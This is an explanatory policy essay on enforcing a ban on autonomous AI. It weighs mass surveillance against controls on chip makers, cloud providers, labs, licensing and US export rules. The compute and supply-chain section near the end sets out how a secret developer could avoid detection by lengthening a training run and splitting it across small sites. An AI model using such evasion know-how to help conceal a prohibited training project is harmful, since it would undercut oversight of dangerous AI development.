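# Enforcing AI Bans Through Chips, Cloud Providers and Labs Instead of Mass Surveillance

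## Why enforcing an AI ban is thought to favour authoritarian states

A ban on autonomous AI would forbid anyone to build or operate systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human direction. Proposed versions differ. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development and forbid the largest projects. A 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that the United Kingdom prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within its borders and then build a coalition of states that do the same. A common worry is that only a state able to watch its whole population could enforce such a ban, so it would work best in the countries with the fewest civil liberties.

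### What a ban would forbid

Aguirre, a physicist, runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he splits the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) into autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wants to prevent the creation of any system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts. A self-driving car could stay legal because it acts on its own but can only drive. So could an "oracle" that answers questions on every subject, which may outdo any professor but does nothing until a person acts on its answers. He uses the term Tool AI for the permitted systems, some of them very powerful, that remain under meaningful human control. On his campaign site, also called Keep the Future Human, the prohibition applies only "until we can guarantee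 they are secure".

The line is blurrier than the definition suggests because all three properties come in degrees. In March 2025 Aguirre could still describe general AI systems as mostly tool-like assistants, but by early 2026 coding agents had spread quickly, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A ban on every system that acts for itself over many steps would therefore outlaw products already in use, while Aguirre's ban would set its threshold somewhere above them. He also concedes that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous.

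How a government might enforce an AI ban depends on how people make AI models. A model consists mainly of weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. Training sets the weights. The computer attempts a task, scores the result, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Both stages use compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

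Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. Aguirre puts the training of the leading models of early 2025 at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Running such a model at the pace of a human reader takes roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. One Nvidia H100, a chip that costs about $40,000, performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A single H100 would need some 300 years to perform the 10²⁵ operations of a training run, and a thousand would need about four months. A handful can run the finished model, which is usually too large to fit in the memory of one chip. The gap is narrower for models that "think" at length before they answer. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 spent 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in one well-known test, which would occupy a single H100 for between twelve days and four months.

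A ban could therefore cover three separate acts, some easier to detect than others. Training a dangerous model takes a great many chips running for months, which means large purchases and electricity bills. Running one takes far fewer chips, and anyone who has the weights can do it, including someone who copied or stole them. Turning a permitted model into an agent may take no new training, only scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop. Aguirre forecasts that human-level agency will most likely come this way. He gives 90 per cent odds to combining today's models with techniques that engineers already know, and 5 per cent to simply making the models bigger.

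### What enforcement involves

Enforcing a rule against any of these acts means detecting a breach, attributing it to somebody, stopping it, and deterring the next one.

Detection is difficult because lawful and unlawful computation look much alike from outside, and Scher acknowledges that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous AI work. Attribution gets harder when the person and the machine are in different countries. Nora Belrose, a critic of proposals to pause AI, predicted in 2023 that illegal labs would operate in countries with a ban and rent hardware remotely from countries without one. Cutting the power can be enough to stop a training run, but nobody can recall weights that have already spread.

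How well deterrence works depends on how much harm a single breach causes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), contrasts carbon emissions with weapons of mass destruction. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, a state can penalise polluters afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape punishment. When a weapon destroys a city, punishment comes too late, and some of the people who would use such a weapon do not fear it. Much of the disagreement over surveillance is about which of these cases autonomous AI resembles. People who believe that one superintelligent system would end human control need detection to be nearly perfect, while those concerned about mass unemployment or widespread fraud can tolerate some violations.

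Advocates of a ban tend to take the stricter view. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls both monitoring and enforcement necessary and draws on the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for ways to verify compliance. Its stated aim is to make evasion difficult and costly, which is less demanding than making it impossible.

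### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Bostrom also made the general argument for watching everyone, which applies to technology as a whole. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. No government could keep the method secret for long or rid the world of glass. Someone would eventually use it, because among millions of people there are always a few who would destroy a city even at the cost of their own lives.

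Bostrom thinks the world is exposed to such a discovery because it is in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Under this condition, states have limited means to stop individuals before they act, the world has limited means to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. To survive easy nukes, states would need "preventive policing", the capacity to monitor citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. His extreme example is the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the feed in real time, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

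People who cite Bostrom's Panopticon often omit that he lists its dangers, including despotism, and does not say whether the world should build it. He treats universal surveillance as the answer to technologies whose ingredients are everywhere. He thinks restricting access to materials works well against threats that need something scarce. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no private group was believed ever to have had one. His argument therefore applies to AI only if the ingredients of dangerous AI are widely available, like glass, rather than scarce, like highly enriched uranium.

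### The authoritarian-advantage argument

Suppose they are like glass. The argument that a ban favours autocracies then goes as follows.

1. Anyone with a computer can breach the ban.
2. A state can find such breaches only by watching everyone who has a computer.
3. Autocracies already watch their populations, while democracies do not and, under their own laws, may not.
4. Autocracies can therefore enforce the ban better than democracies can.

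This is a reconstruction. Different people hold the parts, and the conclusion in this form has no named advocate.

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, gives the clearest defence of the first premise, though he offers it as a forecast. Based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, he estimates that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The finished system might be small enough to run on consumer devices. He cites the brain, which weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, as evidence that this is physically possible. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so on his figures even a ban that made hardware about ten times more expensive would delay developers by only roughly a decade. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed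 further. In computer vision, the amount needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. An ordinary computer might therefore be able to breach a ban later if these trends continue, though this evidence doesn't show that one can today.

Barnett also holds the second premise, and extends it from computers to algorithms. He argues that because algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and published ideas, governments could halt it only with an unprecedented global monitoring apparatus and police who suppress what is now free speech. A commenter on the forum post *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable* writes that as data centres get smaller, a government that wants to control AI has to become more invasive.

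The third premise has solid evidence behind it on what autocracies do. The National Endowment for Democracy's *China Emerging Technologies Report* (2025) describes facial-recognition cameras and "city brains", which combine many data streams to track activity across a city, and which the authorities may use to quell protests before they start. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* finds that China is substantially more likely than other countries to export surveillance AI, and that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy it, especially in years of domestic unrest. The evidence that democracies hold back is weaker, because they have legal limits on surveillance but do not always apply them. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson (2025) warns that AI-powered law enforcement may already be pushing democracies towards authoritarianism, and looks to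 courts and lawmakers to stop it.

Bostrom comes closest to linking that restraint to a failure of enforcement. If a single malicious act could kill billions, he writes, a state that refused to install the necessary controls because its constitution protects privacy would be a "delinquent" member of the international community, comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. He is discussing a hypothetical pandemic weapon, and he does not say that autocracies would do better. A related and more familiar argument concerns the race to build AI. Schneier on Security's *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019) sets out the conventional story that American limits on data collection put the United States behind China, because China can feed its systems more data. Having data to train models is different from having the power to catch people who train them, though the two arguments are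 easily confused.

Even if the argument's premises are all true, they only weakly support its conclusion. Cameras that follow demonstrators do not reveal what a processor is computing. Mass screening also works poorly when offences are rare. In a country of a billion people with a thousand violators, a monitoring system that judges each person correctly 99 per cent of the time would flag 990 of the violators, along with about ten million innocent people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls the political version of this problem "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", in which a regime must choose between accusing too many people and missing too many, and cannot escape the choice with more data or better engineering. The problem is worst when real threats are rare, citizens adapt to surveillance, and officials have reasons to manipulate the figures. A secret AI project run by skilled people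 closely fits that description.

A government can use surveillance to stop its citizens from violating an AI ban, but it has no reason to stop itself. An autocracy that wanted autonomous AI for its army or police would build it. Bostrom makes the general point that when states are the ones with dangerous incentives, it is unclear how domestic surveillance would help, and that strong social control may make conflict between states worse. The argument therefore shows at most that autocracies have an advantage in enforcing a ban against private offenders.

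### The separate worry about tyranny

The authoritarian-advantage argument compares existing regimes. Its critics and defenders often confuse it with a different objection, that enforcement would turn free countries into police states. That objection does have named advocates. Barnett concludes that plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades is "constructing a global police state", though he calls this conclusion uncertain and does not accuse advocates of a pause of wanting one. He adds that the damage could outlast the ban, as the effects of decades of communist rule on eastern German politics outlasted reunification. Belrose similarly argues that the global government needed to enforce a moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which Belrose considers an existential catastrophe.

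The two worries conflict. Autocracies keep their supposed advantage only while democracies refuse to adopt mass surveillance, and if democracies do adopt it, Barnett's fear has come true.

Barnett's list of long-lived prohibitions somewhat weakens his argument. It includes the bans on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and editing the human germline, none of which led to a police state. He answers that countries would have a strong incentive to break an AI ban. He suggests that a country that did so might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined, and that governments have failed to eliminate even tax havens, where the gains are much smaller. This answer depends on his prediction of wealth being right.

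Evidence on how surveillance technology affects democracies is mixed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) reports that mature democracies did not erode after importing surveillance AI, even from China, while weak democracies became less democratic whether they bought Chinese or American systems. The data do not show whether the purchases caused the decline or whether leaders who already wanted more control chose to buy the systems. The imported systems are also far less intrusive than Bostrom's neck tags.

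Doing without a ban has political dangers too. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes free societies as confined to a narrow corridor. Advanced AI could push them out of it towards either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI for surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its authority to private actors with powerful AI. In the discussion under *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of one proposed US–Chinese agreement on AI argues that the outlook for surveillance is worse without the agreement.

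### The chokepoint reply

A third position rejects the assumption behind both worries that enforcement has to reach into ordinary homes. On this view, dangerous AI is like uranium after all, because it depends on chokepoints. A chokepoint is a supplier or stage that an activity cannot do without, that has few substitutes, and that a government can reach. The argument has five premises.

1. A small number of companies supply what frontier AI (AI at or near the highest capability of its time) needs: the chips, the cloud data centres and the models themselves.
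2. Democratic governments can reach those companies through law.
3. Controls on those companies stop the acts that the ban forbids.
4. The controls do not require anyone to watch the public.
5. Frontier AI will go on depending on those companies for as long as the ban has to last.

If all five hold, an ordinary computer cannot breach the ban, so there is no reason to watch its owner. States with jurisdiction over the suppliers would then have the advantage in enforcement, and several of the most important suppliers, such as Nvidia in the United States and the Dutch machine maker ASML, are in democracies.

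Aguirre is the main source for the first two premises and the fourth. He argues that limits on AI computation do not require the "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance" they might seem to, because verification would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the same view of Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, proposed in July 2026. Plan A would require chip factories, chip buyers and data centres to register with the government and submit to inspection. The essay compares this to how the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax, where the rules burden factories and pharmacies but most other people never notice them. The comparison is good but not wholly reassuring, since pharmacies must also record each sale in a database that every doctor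 in the state can consult.

On the third premise, the advocates claim less than their opponents tend to suppose. Aguirre expects caps on compute to prevent runaway superintelligence, but he says they might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, so he adds liability and licensing. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal, and around a 10 per cent chance of reaching the group's benchmark for very advanced AI undetected before 2040. The group puts the chance that the deal itself would collapse or badly degrade by then at about 50 per cent. These are modelled guesses, but if they are roughly right, the larger danger to a ban is that governments will abandon it, which mass surveillance of the public would not prevent.

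Barnett's forecast is a problem for the fifth premise, and Aguirre largely accepts this. He expects compute limits to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and possibly less relevant as algorithms improve. He claims only that the plan would gain time.

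## What makes a supplier a chokepoint

Governments have long enforced rules through third parties who can stop others from breaking them. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should hold such people liable. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire illegal immigrants. These gatekeepers can withhold something the wrongdoer needs, such as a signature on the accounts or a job.

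Holding gatekeepers liable for others' misconduct works under four conditions. First, the misconduct must be serious, and there must be no workable penalty on the wrongdoers that would deter it. Second, the gatekeepers must not already have enough reason of their own to prevent it. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, even when the wrongdoer would rather go to someone else. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

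Anyone who thinks autonomous AI is dangerous enough to ban will grant that violating the ban is serious misconduct. Suppliers have little reason of their own to prevent violations, since a chip maker earns money on every sale. Whether a developer can go to another supplier depends on market shares. Detection is the weak point, because a chip maker knows who bought its chips but generally cannot see what the chips are computing, whereas an auditor reads the client's books.

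### Cutting off and looking in

Suppliers of AI hardware are spread over several countries, so it also matters which government can give them orders. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where many others already are. A state with authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it (the panopticon effect) and cut others off from the hub (the chokepoint effect).

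One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks opened it in 1973, largely to avoid depending on a rival system from a New York bank. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its allies, as long as they agreed, could obtain its records and make it shut other countries out, although nobody had designed it as a weapon.

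The United States can make American internet companies hand over information without asking any ally, but it has no domestic institutions that would let it demand that they cut another country off. So a state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and a law that lets it use the hub in the way it wants. Hubs also don't last forever. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

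Supporters of enforcement through suppliers want to be able to cut off access (the chokepoint effect) while collecting as little information as possible (the panopticon effect). Kraakman's theory suggests that they can't avoid collecting some, because a supplier that knows nothing about its customers can't tell which ones to refuse.

### Why chips are easier to control than code

Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are the best place for a government to intervene because compute has four properties:

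- **Detectability.** Large AI systems need tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and draw tens of megawatts.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one person is using its capacity, nobody else can.
- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and look up how fast they run.
- **Supply chain concentration.** Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and new ones would need many years to catch up.

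The researchers rate compute high on all four criteria, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. Few organisations can produce a trained model, but copies spread easily, so it rates high only on concentration. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, though the difference between a physical object and a file is real. The researchers apply their argument only to industrial-scale computing, and recommend that governments leave small-scale hardware alone.

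Sastry and colleagues explain what is worth withholding, Farrell and Newman explain which state can order a company to withhold it, and Kraakman explains whether the company could carry out the order well. A supplier can therefore be a chokepoint but a poor gatekeeper. For example, it may be able to stop all advanced chip production in a country but unable to distinguish a forbidden training run from a weather simulation.

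### The supply chain in 2026

A designer such as Nvidia spends a year or longer laying out a chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. A fabrication plant then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project the pattern using light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The plant packages the finished silicon with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data quickly. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent many of them to AI labs.

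Most of the figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) and other work by Epoch, a research group that estimates them from company accounts, analysts' reports and satellite images. The shares for chip design come from Voronoi's *Ranked*. They are shares of computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share | Jurisdiction |
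|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | All EUV machines | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Nearly all leading AI chips | Taiwan, with plants in the United States, Japan and Germany built or planned |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most of the supply | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | 65.5%, 22%, 5%, 5% and 3% of capacity shipped in late 2025 | United States, except Huawei (China) |
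| Data centres | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025 | United States |
| Frontier labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | About 30% of AI compute at the end of 2025 | United States; Google DeepMind has its head office in London |

Lithography is the narrowest stage of the supply chain. An EUV machine weighs 165 tons, and Sastry and colleagues note that the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some engineers think a manufacturer could make high-end chips without it, but much less efficiently. However, ASML, which makes the machines, is also the supplier furthest from any misconduct. Its machines print chips for phones as well as for AI, and those already delivered will keep working regardless of what the Dutch government decides. Controls on lithography can slow a country's whole chip industry over many years,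 but they can't stop a particular training run.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD compete with one another, but TSMC makes chips for all of them, so a customer who switches between them still depends on the same factories. TSMC also controls essentially all of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, according to Epoch AI. Memory is less concentrated. By industry estimates, SK Hynix has a little over half of sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Samsung and Micron have about a fifth each, so South Korea and the United States would have to act together to cut off the supply.

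Chip design looks like the stage where the chokepoint is weakening. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that shipments of Google's own chips, TPUs, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. Broadcom supplies them and has also begun to ship a chip for OpenAI, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. This reduces Nvidia's power over its customers, but it reduces the American government's power much less, because Google, Broadcom and OpenAI are all American too. Enforcement depends more on the number of governments that would have to cooperate than on the number of companies.

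Ownership of data centres has become more concentrated. The five largest American owners held 63 per cent of AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total, while all Chinese companies together have just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. These figures group compute by the owner's nationality, but many of the American companies' data centres are in other countries, whose governments also have jurisdiction over them.

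A cloud provider is probably the best chokepoint in the supply chain. It can cut a customer off at once, and it knows more than a chip maker does about how much capacity the customer uses and for how long. Major customers include OpenAI, which rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic, which rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. But Google, Meta and SpaceX own data centres, so no independent provider controls their labs' access to chips.

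A lab can act as a gatekeeper when a customer wants to use its hosted model for something illegal, because it can refuse, as an accountant can. But if the law forbids training a certain model, the lab itself is the likely offender, and regulating it is ordinary company regulation. That is manageable because there are few labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

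That still leaves about two thirds of the world's AI compute held by others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Much of the compute held by others serves lawful purposes such as choosing advertisements and recommending videos.

### China's separate supply chain

Every supplier in the table except Huawei is in a democracy. China is building its own version of the chain, partly because American export controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei designs the chips, SMIC fabricates them, and CXMT makes memory. Lithography is the weakest part of this chain. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to build an advanced lithography machine until after 2030, and until then SMIC has to use older equipment, which limits how small it can make its transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many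 transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting.

As a result, Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Memory is currently Huawei's tightest constraint. If it could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

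Huawei has progressed partly by using suppliers that are supposed to be closed to it. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. Smugglers also bring finished chips into China. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI compute.

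Meanwhile China is buying less from the companies that the United States can control, which gives those suppliers less hold over it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips as their government pushed data centres to buy domestic ones. Forkast puts Nvidia's share at only 8 per cent. In May 2026 American officials approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten large Chinese companies, but the deals stalled because the Chinese authorities had not approved them.

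Chinese companies say they can already train large models on domestic hardware. Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Huawei may be decades of factory-building away from matching Nvidia's volume, but a project that breaks a ban needs only enough chips for one training run.

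### How many chips a frontier run needs

The number of chips follows from a short calculation:

chips = total training FLOP ÷ (effective FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Many training runs use 16-bit numbers, which roughly halves the speed, and chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. A reasonable assumption for the effective speed is 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak.

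A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP takes 1.25×10¹² chip-seconds on chips that each perform 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Finishing it in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, requires about 160,000 chips. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, those chips would cost about $5.5 billion, not including the building.

The starting figure is Epoch AI's estimate for the training run of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. In mid-2026 this was still the largest known training run, though larger ones have probably taken place. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The table shows what these figures imply, using Epoch's allowance of 1,453 watts for each H100 chip and the equipment around it.

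| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 160,000 | 230 MW |
| Forum estimate for newer models | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 470 MW |
| Grok 4 plus one year of growth at the trend rate | 2.5×10²⁷ | 800,000 | 1,200 MW |

If training compute has kept growing fivefold every year, the last row is the closest to the largest runs of 2026, but the trend may not have held. A commenter under *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that the flagship models of late 2025 used only 10 to 25 times the training compute of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. That is much slower than fivefold growth every year.

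Even the smallest of these runs needs as much electricity as about 185,000 average American homes. Cooling and other data centre losses add between 10 and 70 per cent, according to Epoch. Newer chips use less power for the same work. Nvidia's GB200 does about two and a half times the work of an H100 for less than one and a half times the power, so the Grok 4 run would need about 64,000 GB200s and 130 megawatts.

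A site that size is hard to hide because it has to get rid of its heat. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to follow a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. To work out when each building started up, the analysts looked for blurred colours on its cooling-tower fans, which show that the fans are turning, and in one case used the cars outside. By August 2026, they estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents and drew 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. They worked from outside the country, without inspectors or information about any private person.

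Horinger has only 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. But if all of Horinger's chips could work on one job as efficiently as H100s, which is a generous assumption for Huawei's chips, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about six months. Smuggled chips, at the median estimate, would be enough for four such runs at once, each taking 90 days.

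Horinger was also never a secret. Construction began with an official ceremony, which a government trying to hide a site would not hold. Sastry and colleagues accept that a developer could conceal a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, although in 2024 nobody had shown that this would work for an AI supercomputer. They also point out that a government can't learn what a data centre is computing unless its owner reports on customers' work or lets someone check.

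The developer can also train for longer and split the run across more sites. Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better hardware and methods overtake them, but a secret project might accept the waste. Over nine months, the Grok 4 run would need about 54,000 H100s instead of 160,000. If the developer split them across ten sites, each would have 5,400 chips and use 8 megawatts, making it very difficult to distinguish from an ordinary data centre. Training across distant sites is slower and technically harder, so the developer would need more chips or more time than these figures suggest.

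Splitting a training run across several sites makes the buildings much harder to detect, but does less to hide the chip purchase. The violator still has to obtain 54,000 advanced chips, and one manufacturer makes nearly all such chips. Sales records are therefore a better safeguard against a careful violator than satellites. The records would have to be very good, though, because even 160,000 H100s are less than 1 per cent of the AI compute that existed at the end of 2025.

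### Hard cases

AI needs electricity as much as it needs chips, and a government can order a utility to disconnect a building. The local grid operator is a chokepoint for any one large site, because the site can't open until the operator allocates it power. But no grid operator is a chokepoint for AI development as a whole, since every country has power stations and a developer can build its own. Farrell and Newman make a similar exception for commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Electricity does need a network, but each region can have its own. Utilities are more useful for detection, because they know which customers draw hundreds of megawatts.

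Code repositories, by contrast, are easy for a government to reach, but developers can do without them. GitHub, an American company owned by Microsoft, hosts much of the software that developers use to build and run AI, and it can take a project down in minutes. However, everyone who has already downloaded the project keeps a working copy and can post it elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues note that the American government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

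Researchers come closer to being a chokepoint. No lab can train a frontier model without them, few people have the skills, and nobody can copy a person. Governments already influence where they work through visas and research grants. But researchers can move abroad, and each one's contribution to a project is hard to measure. Stopping them from working on AI would mean restricting freedom of association and thought and tracking individuals, which enforcement through suppliers is meant to avoid. They do sometimes act as gatekeepers by choice, as when protests by Google employees led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, an American military contract.

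Consumer graphics cards are the most awkward case. Nvidia designs both these cards and the chips in data centres, so a government could restrict new sales through the same company, but it could not recall the millions of cards already in people's computers without going into their homes. This hardly matters yet for frontier training, because home computers lack the very fast connections that training needs between thousands of chips. But someone who has downloaded the weights of a small trained model may need only one card to run it, and doesn't need any supplier's permission.

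## Licensing chips, data centres and training runs

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, but people often use the word for weaker arrangements too. Registration requires a company to tell the government that it exists or that it owns certain equipment. A reporting duty also requires it to describe what it does. Neither makes the company wait for approval. A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law requires. Only licensing lets a government stop an activity in advance by withholding permission, so it is the obvious way to enforce a ban.

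How strict a licensing system is depends on how officials treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Under a presumption of approval, they agree unless they find a problem. Case-by-case review falls between the two. A ban with a few exceptions is in effect a licensing system with a strong presumption of denial. If every applicant gets a licence, the system does little more than register applicants and make them wait.

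### What a licence can attach to

A government could require a licence at any of six points between the chip factory and the public.

| Activity | Who applies | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a chip | Chip maker or exporter | The seller keeps the chip |
| Reselling or moving a chip | Current owner | The chip stays where it is |
| Operating a data centre | Owner or operator | The site may not switch on its AI chips |
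| Renting compute to a customer | Cloud provider | The provider turns the customer away |
| Training a model | Lab | The lab may not start, even if it has the chips |
| Releasing a model | Lab | The public can't get the model, but the lab still has it |

Governments can enforce licences for chip sales and cloud accounts through the supplier. If Nvidia may not ship the chips, enforcement doesn't depend on the customer's cooperation. When a lab owns its data centre, no supplier can block a training run, so refusing a licence works only if inspectors can tell what the chips are doing or the lab fears the penalty.

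A release licence is the last to apply and the least effective against autonomous AI. It can keep weights from spreading, but a lab that is refused one can still run the model as an agent on its own machines. A government enforcing a ban would probably combine several licences, using chip sales records to find data centres and then checking the training runs there.

### American export licences

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already licenses AI chips, but only for use by foreigners. It measures them by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,840.

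The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, loosened controls on some chip sales to China and Macau. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Officials used to deny licences for these chips by default, but now review applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

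Several of the conditions protect American buyers and have little to do with security. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States. Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, measured by computing capacity.

The conditions on customers are closer to what an AI ban would need. The exporter must submit the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, which are the buyer's checks on who will use the chips. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Military users may not access the chips, even over the internet. The licence also restricts models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents the chips out, neither it nor its customers may pass on the weights of those models to anyone the application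 did not name, unless the bureau agrees.

The rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of chips from each shipment before it leaves the country, to confirm that they are no faster than the exporter claims. The laboratory doesn't test any AI model, so the requirement is no precedent for testing the safety of models.

The bureau expected the change to add about 100 applications a year. Licensing chip sales involves few parties because the market has few sellers.

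Until November 2026, this system had a large gap. The bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet did not count as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

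The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows the gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Officials decide licence applications case by case. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face export restrictions. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

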